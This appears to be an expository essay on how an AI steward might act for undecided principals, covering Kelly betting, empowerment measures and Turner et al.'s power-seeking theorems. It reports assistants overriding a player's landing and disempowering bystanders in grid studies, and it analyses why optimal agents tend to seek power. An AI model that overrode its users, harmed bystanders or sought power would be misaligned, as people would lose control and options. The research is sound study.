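Even without a good like Z, Radner's theorem applies only to principals with certain preferences. Of the two conditions he considers most restrictive, one is that no other mix be equally profitable at the turnpike prices. The other is that preferences over final states be homogeneous, which makes them homothetic, like those in the table of chips and forest. Someone who wants ten units of X and has no use for an eleventh doesn't meet this second condition. The steward could satisfy this person after four periods, and the other sixteen periods would add nothing.

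Conversion also has to be quick. Suppose it takes one period to turn machines into X but ten to turn them into Y, perhaps because Y is a fair court system and judges need training. With 20 periods in all, people who want Y have to stop adding machines after the tenth, when they have 58, and they end up with 173 units of Y. If the principals are still undecided in the eleventh period, the steward can't keep adding machines at full speed without giving up some of the Y it could have made. The principals can therefore wait to decide, but only until a deadline that comes earlier for goals with slower conversion.

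The theorem also describes a closed economy with no competitors. The strategy-stealing assumption is about a contest with rivals, where a steward that put everything into machines and nothing into guarding them might lose them all in the eighteenth period. Once the steward has to spend resources on guards, its best plan depends on what the rivals do as well as on technology.

The most serious restriction may be that only the final state counts. Trélat and Zuazua study a more general problem, in which the planner has to get from a starting state x₀ to a final state x₁ in time T and also cares about what happens on the way. They measure this with a running cost, which increases as the system and the planner's actions move away from what the planner would like. For a broad class of such problems, they prove that the best path's distance from the turnpike x̄ at time t is at most

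C(‖x₀ − x̄‖ + ‖x₁ − x̄‖)(e^(−νt) + e^(−ν(T−t))),

where C and ν are constants that don't depend on the two end states or on T. If ν is 0.5, each exponential is below 0.01 once the plan is ten periods from the corresponding end. A planner can therefore do nearly as well as possible by going to the turnpike, staying there and leaving shortly before the end.

This is a strong result about the initial and final states, but x̄ still depends on what the planner wants along the way, because it is the steady state with the lowest running cost. Two planners who differ only about the final state share a turnpike, but they may have different ones if they also differ about how people should live in the meantime.

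For example, suppose the principals live off the machines while they deliberate, and this lowers the growth factor from 1.5 to 1.3 per period. They end up with about 439 units of X instead of 6,650. Whether that loss is worthwhile depends on how much they value the lives lived in the meantime. Impatience also matters. If someone values a unit of X 40% less with each period of delay, waiting one more period multiplies the value of the result by 1.5 × 0.6, or 0.9, so it is better to convert at once.

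### How much to stake

In the machine example, the steward knew exactly how fast its stock would grow. Real investments are uncertain, so a steward has to decide how much to risk.

Suppose it can repeatedly make an even-money bet that it wins 60% of the time. It stakes a fraction f of its wealth each round, so a win multiplies its wealth by 1 + f and a loss by 1 − f. The average growth in the logarithm of its wealth is

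g(f) = 0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f),

which is highest at f = 0.2, where it is about 0.020 a round. This is an example of the Kelly rule. John Kelly, an associate of the information theorist Claude Shannon, published it in 1956. For an even-money bet with a probability p of winning, where p is at least a half, the rule is to stake 2p − 1, as *A Quantum Double-or-Nothing Game* explains.

Staking 20%, as the Kelly rule prescribes, multiplies expected wealth by 1.04 a round, while staking everything multiplies it by 1.2. Over 20 rounds, expected wealth grows 2.2-fold with the Kelly stake and 38-fold with the full one. But a steward that stakes everything survives only if it wins all 20 bets, which has a probability of 0.6²⁰, or about one in 27,000. If it does, its wealth grows about a millionfold. A steward that follows the Kelly rule and wins 12 of the 20 bets, the most likely number, ends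 with 1.5 times its starting wealth.

The Kelly rule can look like a neutral definition of fast growth. Over a long enough series of bets, the share of wins settles near 60%, and a steward using the Kelly stake almost certainly ends up richer than one using any other fixed stake. *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* defends growth over time as a standard for choosing between gambles. It argues that people can abuse the freedom to pick a utility function (a scale for how much different amounts of wealth are worth) to justify reckless behaviour. The argument is attractive for a steward, which will live through only one of the possible histories and can't collect their average.

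### Samuelson's objection

Paul Samuelson (2011), in *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences*, first published in 1971, accepted that the rule makes a bettor virtually certain to end up richer. He denied that this makes it the best rule for everyone, because how much richer or poorer the bettor ends up in the unlikely cases also matters, and people can reasonably differ about how much weight those cases deserve. In the abstract of *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (2011), first published in 1979, he again conceded that a Kelly bettor will almost surely "beat me who acts to meet my own tastes for risk".

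Economists often describe such tastes with a number η, called relative risk aversion. A person with constant η values wealth w at w^(1−η)/(1−η), or at ln w if η is 1. At η = 0, every extra dollar is worth the same. At η = 1, every doubling is worth the same, and at η = 2, each doubling is worth half as much as the one before. In the 60% bet, the best fraction f of wealth to stake satisfies (1 + f)/(1 − f) = 1.5^(1/η) if η is above 0. If η is 0, the best choice is to stake everything.

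| Risk aversion η | Best stake | Average wealth after 20 rounds | Median wealth after 20 rounds | Win rate at which the Kelly rule gives this stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 38.3 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 4.4 | 1.02 | 69% |
| 1 | 20% | 2.2 | 1.50 | 60% |
| 2 | 10% | 1.5 | 1.35 | 55% |
| 5 | 4% | 1.2 | 1.16 | 52% |

These stakes don't depend on how many rounds remain. Samuelson proved that for any η other than 1, the Kelly stake is not optimal and does not become a good approximation, however long the series.

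The last column illustrates a result from Eden, Larry Samuelson and Steiner's *The Importance of Unlikely Events* (2026). Over long horizons, anyone with constant risk aversion should invest like a Kelly bettor with a distorted view of the odds. Someone with η = 2 knows that the win rate is 60% but bets like a Kelly bettor who expects 55%, because rare losing streaks make up most of what is at stake for them. Rare winning streaks matter most for someone with η below 1, and the typical history matters most only at η = 1. Eden and colleagues don't take a position on which attitude is right, though they mention that one philosopher regards people who chase tiny chances of enormous rewards as fanatics.

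Measuring growth differently can also change the best stake. *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty* analyses the same 60% bet but divides average log growth by its standard deviation, so the score depends on how steady growth is as well as how fast. By this measure, it is best not to bet.

One could still defend the Kelly rule as a default if most people turned out to have η near 1. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* reports an experiment that gives some support for this. Participants' choices were close to those of someone with η = 1 when gambles multiplied their wealth, but the same people were close to η = 0 when gambles added or subtracted fixed amounts. How people gamble with their own money also might not reflect what they would want done with a galaxy.

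### Portfolio turnpikes

There are also turnpike theorems for investment. *Abstract, Classic, and Explicit Turnpikes* (Guasoni, Kardaras and colleagues, 2011) traces them to Jan Mossin's work in 1968, which Leland, Ross and Hakansson extended in the early 1970s. The theorems cover people whose attitude to risk changes as they get richer. If wealth keeps growing and the horizon is distant, their best investments today approach those of someone with constant risk aversion, so most of the peculiarities of their preferences stop affecting the choice.

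Suppose a person needs 10 to live on and values wealth w at ln(w − 10). Their relative risk aversion is w/(w − 10), which is 2 when they have 20 and about 1.01 when they have 1,000. In the 60% bet, they should set aside the 10 and apply the Kelly rule to the rest, staking 10% of their wealth in the first case and 19.8% in the second. If they can expect to become very rich, the 10 hardly affects how they invest.

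A steward therefore needs to know much less about its principals than it might seem, but it must know their risk aversion at high wealth. Huberman and Ross (1983), in *Portfolio Turnpike Theorems, Risk Aversion, and Regularly Varying Utility Functions*, showed that an investor's best policy converges as the horizon lengthens if and only if their relative risk aversion converges as their wealth grows, although the "if" half needs important qualifications. The limiting value of their relative risk aversion expresses a value judgement, roughly about how much a second galaxy is worth to someone who already has one.

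The portfolio theorems assume that growth or discounting makes high wealth decisive. Eden and colleagues drop that assumption and consider people who hope for extraordinary wealth but also dread ruin. Such people should pursue the most promising growth they can find, unless their fear of ruin outweighs it. In this case, the steward also needs a second number, these people's risk aversion at very low wealth.

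Averaging over the principals' possible attitudes doesn't solve the problem. Guasoni and colleagues consider a retirement fund that pools the savings of people with different levels of risk aversion and maximizes a weighted sum of their expected utilities. Over a long horizon, the manager should invest as if the fund belonged entirely to its least risk-averse member, whatever the positive weights. Suppose a steward gives 99% of the weight to a value system with η = 2 and 1% to one with η = 0.5. Once its wealth has grown about 21-fold, an extra dollar adds more to the weighted sum through the second value system than through the first, and the gap widens as wealth grows, so the average can end up favoring the value system with 1% of the weight.

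### Wanting more and having enough

Final goals differ widely in how much they gain from extra resources. Principals who want as many happy digital minds as possible, and who value each new mind as much as the last, have η = 0. For them, doubling the resources doubles the good they can do. Over 20 rounds of the 60% bet, the Kelly rule would give them 94% fewer minds in expectation than staking everything every time. Staking everything is therefore their best policy, even though it will almost certainly leave them with no minds at all. Some people will take this as a reason to doubt that value should be linear in resources, but a steward that acts on that doubt is not neutral between final goals.

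Now suppose other principals want one forest and a fair court system, which together cost $1 million. If the steward already has the $1 million, they have nothing to gain from betting. If it followed the Kelly rule for 20 rounds anyway, it would have about a one in four chance of losing at least a third of the money. But if the forest and the courts cost $2 million and there were time for only one bet, the same principals would want the steward to stake everything. Samuelson found a similar pattern for people whose utility has both an upper and a lower limit. Compared with a Kelly bettor, they should usually take more risk when poor and less when rich.

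Anyone who prefers more wealth to less would rather back the side that wins 60% of the time than the side that wins 40%, at the same odds and for the same stake, and would welcome a cheaper way to make the same investment. A steward can make both choices without knowing its principals' attitude to risk, but it can't choose the size of the stake without assuming one.

Under competition, caution can shrink an investor's share of total wealth as well as slow its growth. Suppose humans start with 99% of all wealth and stake 10% a round because their risk aversion is 2, while a rival with the other 1% makes the same bets with the Kelly stake. After 1,000 rounds with the usual share of wins, the rival's wealth has grown about 150 times as much as theirs, and the humans hold only about 40% of the total. They could have kept their 99% by copying the rival's stake, but that would have meant taking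 more risk than they wanted. Principals who need only a forest and a court system might reasonably let the rival become richer than them, as long as it couldn't use its winnings to take the forest.

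## Empowerment: how many futures an agent's actions can bring about

Plans for growth don't specify how much a given holding would let the principals do. Empowerment, the measure of control that Takahashi and Hayashi divide by energy use, is an attempt to capture that directly. *Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) observes that a bacterium does better with more sugar around it, a chimpanzee with higher status and a person with more money, and suggests that all three benefit because they gain options. Their companion paper, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), proposes as a rule of thumb that anyone who doesn't know what to do should seek positions with more control, and undecided principals are in roughly that situation.

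### Actions as a signal

Two actions can have the same result, and one action can have different results at different times, so counting an agent's actions isn't enough. Klyubin and colleagues therefore borrowed the idea of a channel from information theory, which is anything that carries a signal from a sender to a receiver, sometimes with errors. Here the signal is a sequence of n actions, the channel is the world, and the receiver is the agent's own sensor, read after the last action. Empowerment is the most information that this reading could carry about which actions the agent took.

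Let a be a sequence of actions and s a sensor state n steps later. The world determines p(s|a), the probability of each sensor state after each sequence. If the agent chose sequences at random with probabilities p(a), the overall probability of s would be p(s) = Σ p(a) p(s|a), summed over all sequences. The mutual information between actions and sensor, in bits, is then

I(A; S) = Σ p(a) p(s|a) log₂[p(s|a)/p(s)],

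summed over all sequences and sensor states. This equals the uncertainty about the sensor state before anyone knows the actions, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Empowerment is the highest value that any choice of p(a) can give:

E = max I(A; S), over all p(a).

The best p(a) serves only to calculate the score, and the agent never has to behave that way.

Suppose an agent has four actions, two of which have the same result, so there are three distinct outcomes. If it chose all four actions equally often, the outcomes would have probabilities of a half, a quarter and a quarter, which gives 1.5 bits. If it chose each of the two duplicate actions half as often as each of the others, the three outcomes would be equally likely, which gives the maximum, log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. When results are certain, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can reach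 and tell apart. If all four actions left the sensor in the same state, empowerment would be 0 bits.

Empowerment is lower when an agent's actions sometimes have the wrong effect. A two-way switch that always works gives the agent 1 bit of empowerment. If the switch ends up in the wrong position 10% of the time, 0.47 bits of uncertainty about its position remain even when we know which way the agent pushed it, so empowerment falls to 0.53 bits.

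An example in Jung, Polani and Stone's *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) shows why the definition uses a maximum. An agent has 100 actions, of which 99 have the same effect and one has a different effect. If it chose them all equally often, the mutual information would be only about 0.08 bits, as if it had almost no control. The maximum is 1 bit, because the agent has two distinct options, and adding more actions that duplicate one of them doesn't change that.

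### Finding the maximum

The standard way to find the best p(a) is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which starts by giving every sequence of actions the same probability. It then scores each sequence by how much its results differ from the average results:

d(a) = Σ p(s|a) log₂[p(s|a)/p(s)].

The algorithm multiplies each sequence's probability by 2^d(a), rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1, and repeats until they stop changing. In the example with four actions, d(a) is 1 for the two duplicates and 2 for the others, so the algorithm multiplies the duplicates' probabilities by 2 and the others' by 4. After rescaling, each duplicate has a probability of one sixth and each of the others has one third. These probabilities are already optimal after one round, but noisy problems usually take many.

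Empowerment is hard to compute because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with their length. An agent with five possible actions has 3,125 sequences of five steps and almost 10 million sequences of ten. When states vary continuously, estimating the results of each action also takes a lot of sampling, and *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) concludes that the standard algorithm requires too much computation for a robot to use while it operates. Most experiments with empowerment therefore optimize a substitute. *Empowerment – an Introduction* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) describes a shortcut that keeps only the few sequences that contribute most and extends those. Other researchers train neural networks to estimate the information, or replace it with something simpler, such as how widely an agent's final positions vary.

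### Which differences count

Empowerment is silent in the sense used earlier, because its formula contains no goals or prices. But someone still has to decide which outcomes count as different. Klyubin and colleagues ask whether turning a page with the left hand has a different result from turning it with the right. The answer depends on whether the result includes the feeling in the hand or only the visible page.

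Empowerment is defined to count only effects that the agent itself perceives. A neurosurgeon may notice that a patient can make a certain neuron fire, but if the patient never perceives any effect, this ability adds nothing to the patient's empowerment. Likewise, a donor in Dominica gains no empowerment from being able to save a life in Africa unless news of it reaches her.

Changing an agent's sensor can change which situations have the highest empowerment, even if the world and the actions stay the same. Klyubin and colleagues placed an agent on an endless grid with a box it could push. At each step the agent could stay put or move one cell, so in five steps it could reach 61 cells. When its sensor registered only its own position, its empowerment was log₂ 61, or 5.93 bits, wherever it started. When the sensor also registered the box's position, empowerment rose to as much as 7.79 bits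 near the box, because the agent could distinguish about 221 combinations of positions. An agent that maximized empowerment would therefore have a reason to head for the box only if its sensor registered the box's position.

A steward's choice between selling its forest and holding it can depend on the sensor in the same way. Suppose that after SELL it could set up its computers in 12 different ways but could no longer affect the forest, which the buyer has felled. After HOLD it could set up its computers in only 4 ways, but it could also still decide what happens to the forest. (These numbers are invented, and every result is certain.)

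| What the sensor distinguishes | Empowerment after SELL | Empowerment after HOLD |
|---|---|---|
| Computer setups only | 3.58 bits | 2 bits |
| Computer setups, and whether the forest stands | 3.58 bits | 3 bits |
| Computer setups, and six conditions of the forest | 3.58 bits | 4.58 bits |
| Only whether the forest stands | 0 bits | 1 bit |

SELL ranks first in the first two rows and HOLD in the last two. None of these sensors registers trust, so the main benefit of ALLY wouldn't appear in any row. Requiring the sensor to register everything wouldn't settle the ranking, because the second and third rows both cover the forest and still rank the options differently. How finely to divide the forest's conditions depends on which differences matter, and principals who love forests will want more divisions than principals who love computers.

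*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes the choice of sensor explicit. It represents the full future state as a list of numbers X and the sensor as a matrix C, and the agent's empowerment concerns only the output CX. The paper describes C as selecting the parts of the state that the agent seeks to control. Choosing C is therefore close to choosing the agent's goals, although C doesn't specify which values of those parts would be good.

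The paper also adds random noise to the sensor, because an agent that could set a continuous quantity and read it perfectly would have infinite capacity. The amount of noise determines how finely the sensor distinguishes states. In the simplest case, a quantity contributes ½ log₂(1 + r) bits, where r is the variance the agent can cause divided by the variance of the noise. If r is 15 for the area of a forest, it contributes 2 bits. A satellite that cut the typical measurement error by a factor of about four would raise this to 4 bits without changing the forest.

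When an agent can affect several quantities, the calculation divides a limited amount of control effort among them. More effort goes to those that respond most strongly relative to the noise, and the least responsive may get none. A quantity that gets none adds nothing to the agent's empowerment, however much someone cares about it.

### How far ahead to look

The horizon n also affects which positions score well. Klyubin and colleagues calculated empowerment in a 100-cell maze for horizons of one, two, five and ten steps. With one step, a cell's score depends only on the walls next to it, and scores range from 1 to 2.32 bits. With ten steps, scores range from 4.50 to 6.41 bits, and the highest-scoring cells tend to have short routes to the rest of the maze.

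If the agent had enough steps to get from any cell to any other, every cell would score log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, so the agent could not use the scores to choose between cells. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods". They conclude that empowerment can guide an agent only if there are limits on what the agent can sense and do. This is a problem if the steward is a very capable AI, which might be able to reach almost any state its sensors could detect.

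The problem is smaller when changes are irreversible. Every move in the maze can be undone, but a steward that loses the last member of a species can't get the species back, however long the horizon. A long horizon erases only the differences that the steward could later reverse, which seems right for people who may deliberate for a long time. The choice of horizon still matters when recovery is slow. Suppose a felled forest takes 300 years to grow back. Over a 50-year horizon it counts as lost, but over 500 years the calculation may show little difference between selling the forest and keeping it. Principals who want to walk in the forest themselves need the shorter horizon.

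### Plans, knowledge and noise

In the original definition of empowerment, the agent fixes its sequence of actions in advance (open-loop). In the closed-loop version, it can respond to what it observes as it acts. Suppose a lever turns a light red or green, but a coin toss each morning decides which direction gives which colour. An agent that must choose a direction the night before has 0 bits of control, because the light will be red half the time whichever way it pushes. If it can instead see the result of the toss before choosing, it has 1 bit.

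*Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) distinguishes general empowerment, which averages over the states the world might be in, from empowerment in a particular state. In the lever example, general empowerment is 0 bits, although the agent has 1 bit in each state. So the score also depends on what we assume the agent knows.

Open-loop plans are easier to calculate, and Salge and colleagues expected the closed-loop version to make little difference in most settings. But people who deliberate for decades will surely respond to what they learn, so the closed-loop version suits undecided principals better. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses the closed-loop version to score the position of a person who has a robot assistant. Each of the person's actions may depend on everything that has happened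 so far, and the outcome is the whole path of states. Two routes to the same place therefore count as two outcomes, which makes sense if people care about how they live on the way, but not if only the destination matters.

The treatment of noise also involves a judgement. If we counted the outcomes an agent could possibly cause, the unreliable switch would get the full 1 bit. Channel capacity gives it about half that, because it counts influence only to the extent that it shows up reliably in the sensor. By this measure, a working light switch has 1 bit, while a button that has a 10% chance of restoring a lost forest and otherwise does nothing has about 0.05 bits. People who love forests would much rather have the button. Channel capacity therefore includes an attitude to risk, as the Kelly rule does.

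### Helping someone whose goal is unknown

Researchers first used empowerment mainly to motivate artificial agents that had no task. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE* ("Assistance via Empowerment"), used it to help people whose goals the assistant didn't know. They added a term proportional to the human's empowerment to the assistant's reward, hoping that the assistant would remove obstacles instead of guessing the person's goal.

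The first test was a grid in which heavy blocks trapped a simulated human, and only the assistant could move the blocks. Each method had 100 trials with different goals. When the human started in the centre, the empowerment assistant always succeeded, in an average of 4.8 steps. An assistant that inferred the goal from the human's movements also always succeeded, in 2.6 steps, when it considered only two possible goals and one of them was right. It succeeded in 55% of trials when neither was right, and in 50% when it treated every cell as a possible goal. It sometimes put a block on the real goal, and the human then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further clue.

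Then 20 people played a game in which they had to land a spacecraft with the help of an automated copilot that couldn't see the landing site. True empowerment would have taken too long to compute, so the copilot got a bonus for states from which ten random continuations ended in widely varying positions. People landed successfully 33% of the time with this copilot and 17% of the time with one that had no bonus. They agreed more strongly that it made parts of the task easier. They also tended to report having more control, but that difference wasn't statistically significant after correction for the number of questions.

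Du and colleagues acknowledge that the bonus is a crude substitute. Final positions can vary because of the agent's choices or because of noise in the environment, so a swimmer adrift in a storm might score well despite having no control. The substitute works only if the noise is small and about the same everywhere.

When the researchers gave the bonus too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and kept the craft hovering. The player wanted to land, but a craft on the ground can't go anywhere. Salge and colleagues had warned that an agent maximizing empowerment won't seek a goal that leaves it with few options. Keeping options open may be right for undecided principals until they choose such a goal. The steward would then have to stop maximizing their empowerment, but it can't determine when to stop from the measure alone.

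*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) gives a more familiar example. Having a child leaves a family with fewer choices of holiday, but nobody would want an assistant to prevent people from having children.

### Control people use and control they could have

To handle larger problems, Myers and colleagues dropped the maximum. Their "effective empowerment" is the mutual information between what the person actually does and what happens later, summed over time, with later steps counting less. They trained neural networks to predict future states with and without the person's current action as an input. The difference between the two predictions indicates how much the action matters.

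They tested the method in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. A model trained to imitate people stood in for the human player. In each of the three kitchens they report, the average score was higher with their assistant than with any of the alternatives. In the most cramped kitchen, it was 91 with their assistant, 69 with one that acted at random, 39 with one that inferred the player's reward, and 5 with the method of Du and colleagues. In another kitchen, the assistant waited for the player to put an onion in an empty pot and then added one itself, even though another pot was nearly full. It followed the player's lead because its objective rewarded making the player's actions matter.

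Dropping the maximum makes the measure depend on a person's habits. Someone who always turns left at a junction has 0 bits of effective empowerment there, even if the road to the right is open, since their choice is never in doubt. Closing that road would not change the measure. This may be acceptable in a kitchen, where the player already wants to make soup. But undecided principals may eventually want something they have never tried, so a steward that protected only the control they currently use could lose options they turn out to need.

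Myers and colleagues also looked for a link between empowerment and getting what one wants. They proved that if the assistant looks far enough ahead, then

√E ≤ (β/e) J,

where E is the person's effective empowerment, J is the average reward the person gets across many possible goals, β measures how consistently they pursue those goals, and e is about 2.718. High empowerment therefore guarantees a certain average reward. The proof assumes that every state is reachable and that the possible goals are spread evenly over the model's states. Suppose the model lists 90 states in which a computer is set up differently and 10 in which a forest is. An average goal then puts 90% of its weight on the computer, only because whoever built the model described the computer in more detail.

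### Empowerment with language models

Programmers often accept a long block of code from an AI assistant and then have to fix the part where the assistant guessed wrong. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to write only the predictable part and leave the next real decision to the programmer.

The training examples came from programs that people had already written. At a random point in a program, a language model estimated the probability of each next piece of text, and the training example was the longest stretch whose combined probability stayed above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 50% and the next four pieces have probabilities of 95%, 90%, 80% and 40%. The first three have a combined probability of 68% and all four have only 27%, so the assistant would learn to suggest three pieces and stop. When someone's next words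 are easy to predict, their choice of words carries little information about the future, so their empowerment is low and the assistant takes over that part.

In a study with 18 people, participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time. They accepted its suggestions 31% more often and deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. In a separate test, another language model played the programmer, and its success rate on difficult problems was on average 192% higher with this assistant than with one trained in the ordinary way on the same kind of text. The human study is small, but it suggests that an assistant can be useful by stopping its suggestions at the right point.

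The method works without anyone stating a goal, but it relies on a model of what people usually write. It will tend to finish a program in the usual way if that way is common enough, and a programmer with unusual aims has to reject the suggestion, which takes a moment. A steward that applied the same rule to land might sell it because most owners would have, and undecided principals with unusual values couldn't undo the sale afterwards.

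Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, measured how much control AI agents themselves have. They wanted a test of general ability that didn't need a long list of tasks. Different wordings can describe the same state, as "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" do, so a method that treats every wording as a new state will miscount. Their estimator turns each description into a list of numbers, with similar lists for descriptions that have similar meanings. It then compares predictions made with and without the agent's action, much as Myers and colleagues did.

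Song and colleagues tested the estimate on text versions of a small grid and of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods, where they could also calculate effective empowerment directly. The rank correlation between the estimated and direct values was between 0.80 and 0.94, where 1 means identical rankings. On the grid, an agent shut in by fixed boxes had very little empowerment, one with an open route had more, and one that could move the boxes had the most. Empowerment also correlated with average task performance, including when agents used websites and software tools.

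That makes it a promising gauge of ability, but it still depends on a choice of which differences count, which is now built into the model that converts text into numbers. If the model gives two descriptions of a forest almost the same list of numbers, a steward that can change the forest from one to the other will get almost no credit for it. An engineer can read the matrix C and argue about it, which is much harder to do with millions of learned parameters.

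### When one person's control costs another's

An assistant that maximizes one person's empowerment has no reason to protect anyone else's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied this on five-by-five grids shared by a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each walked toward a goal, and a new one appeared whenever they reached it. Only the assistant could move the boxes that blocked their way. It learned either to maximize the user's effective empowerment over the next three steps or to infer the user's goal and help the user reach it.

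The researchers generated 100 random layouts for each of four sets of abilities. They counted the bystander as disempowered if the bystander's effective empowerment over the episode was lower than with an assistant that acted at random.

| What the assistant could do | Bystander disempowered: assistant maximizes user's empowerment | Bystander disempowered: assistant infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
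| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The difference between the two objectives is statistically significant only in the last two rows. Some of the harm came from the assistant getting in the bystander's way. In one layout, an assistant that could only push boxes ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. In another, the bystander began trapped in a corner, and the assistant left the box in place because freeing the bystander would not have helped the user.

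When the assistant was most capable, it did less harm by pursuing the user's empowerment than by pursuing an inferred goal. Yang and colleagues suggest that the assistant inferring goals treated the bystander's movements as interference and learned to stop them. The assistant pursuing empowerment calculated the user's empowerment as if the bystander moved at random, so it already expected those movements and had less reason to prevent them. If this is right, the lower figure of 27% partly reflects an assumption about bystanders, and might not hold for an assistant that modelled them as people with their own plans.

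These are tiny worlds with simulated people, and the paper counts any fall in empowerment, however slight, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often or how badly a real assistant would hurt someone. But the mechanism requires only a shared bottleneck. In the paper's example, an AI that keeps a manager's options open by reserving every meeting room leaves other people with fewer options.

The researchers also tried an assistant that maximized the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Among 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached fewer goals as a result. The researchers chose to weight the two equally, and they point out that there is no ground truth about whom to prioritize. The assistant also has to know what each bystander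 can do. This is feasible on a grid with one bystander, but a steward that trades in world markets has billions of bystanders, most of whom it will never observe.

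## POWER: average achievable value over many reward functions

Empowerment rises with the number of outcomes an agent can reliably bring about, whether or not anybody would want them. An alternative is to take many possible goals, work out how well the agent could do at each from its current state, and average the results. Turner, Smith and colleagues developed such a measure, called POWER, in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021). They based it on a philosophical view that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals.

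"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" uses POWER to study whether highly capable AI agents would tend to seek power whatever their goals were. It doesn't propose POWER as something for an AI to maximize on anyone's behalf. But POWER is an obvious candidate for a steward to maximize when its principals are undecided, because it is an average over goals they might end up with.

### The definition

The POWER of a state s is

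POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s, R) − R(s)].

R is a reward function, and R(s) is the reward it gives in the present state s. E averages over D, a list of possible reward functions with a probability for each. The discount rate γ is a number between 0 and 1, and a reward t steps from now counts γᵗ times as much as a reward now. V(s, R) is the optimal value of s under R at that discount rate.

To calculate POWER, we draw a reward function R from D and find the largest total discounted reward the agent could collect from s onward. We subtract R(s) because the agent gets it whatever it does next. The weights on the later rewards, γ + γ² + γ³ + …, add up to γ/(1 − γ), so multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into a weighted average of those rewards. Without this rescaling, the totals would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1. We then average the results over all reward functions, weighted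 by their probability under D.

Suppose an agent can turn left, to a junction with one exit, or right, to a junction with three. Each exit leads to a different end state, where the agent stays forever. D gives every state an independent random reward, uniform between 0 and 1. At the left junction, the agent can reach only one end state, whose reward averages 1/2, so the junction's POWER is 1/2. At the right junction, it can pick the best of three end states. If their rewards are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4, it goes to the second and gets 0.9 at every later step. The best of n such rewards averages n/(n + 1), so the right junction's POWER is 3/4.

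Empowerment would rank the junctions in the same order, at 0 and 1.58 bits, but the two measures can disagree. Turner and colleagues object that empowerment measures control at one future moment and can miss control over the path to it. Suppose a traveller passes through one of two valleys and then stops in one of two towns. Whether each valley leads to a different town or both valleys lead to both towns, the traveller has two possible positions after each step, so empowerment is 1 bit in both cases. But a traveller who can combine any valley with any town can choose the better of each. If the valley and the town count equally and have uniform rewards, the best trip is worth 1.33 on average when the traveller can combine them freely and 1.23 otherwise. POWER reflects this difference because optimal value includes rewards along the way, and versions of empowerment that count whole paths reflect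 it too.

POWER also changes little when an agent makes a move it can quickly undo. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can get from either of two states to the other in one step with certainty, the states' POWER differs by at most 1 − γ times the range of possible rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ at 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. A patient steward that bought chips it could return the next day would barely change its POWER, while felling an old forest could change it a lot. For people who may deliberate for decades, this is an improvement on market value.

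### What the theorems establish

The figures of 1/2 and 3/4 depend on D. If D contained only the goal of being in the left end state, the left junction would have a POWER of 1 and the right junction 0. Turner and colleagues therefore limit their claim that a state with more options has more POWER to most rearrangements of any D.

An agent following a plan from a given state spends a certain amount of discounted time in each state. Turner and colleagues record these amounts for each plan and treat the set of records as the agent's options. They call a plan dominated if no reward function makes it the single best plan. Alternating between two states is dominated, for example, if the agent could stay in either one. State s has at least as many options as state s′ if we can swap some pairs of states so that the record of every undominated plan from s′ turns into the record of a plan from s. In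 the tree, we swap the two junctions, and the left end state with one of the three on the right. The only plan available at the left junction then becomes one of the plans available at the right junction.

We can similarly permute D, keeping the same rewards and probabilities but assigning the rewards to different states. Turner and colleagues prove that if s has at least as many options as s′, then for every D with bounded rewards and every discount rate, at least as many permuted versions of D give s the higher POWER as give it to s′. If s also has an undominated plan with no counterpart among those of s′, then for at least one such D and discount rate, more permuted versions favor s than favor s′.

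They compare this to a vote among the permuted versions. If a version gives s′ more POWER, applying the swap to it produces a version that gives s more POWER, and the swap never turns two different versions into the same one. Each vote for s′ is therefore matched by a different vote for s, so s gets at least as many votes as s′.

The tree has seven states: the start, two junctions and four end states. Suppose D contains a single goal, which gives a reward of 1 in one state and 0 elsewhere. D then has seven permuted versions, one for each state. The right junction has more POWER in three of them and the left junction in one. They tie in the other three, because the agent can't return to the start or to either junction. The theorem holds for most versions and not for all because one version favours the left junction. If D already treats every state alike, as independent uniform rewards do,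 permuting it changes nothing, so the state with more options has at least as much POWER under D itself.

A second theorem compares two actions, a and b. Suppose the plans that begin with a contain a copy of those that begin with b. If the agent can't return to its present state after b, then a leads to at least as much POWER on average for most versions of D. And if the agent can reach the states beyond a and b only by taking one of those actions now, then a is also at least as likely as b to be optimal for most versions of D.

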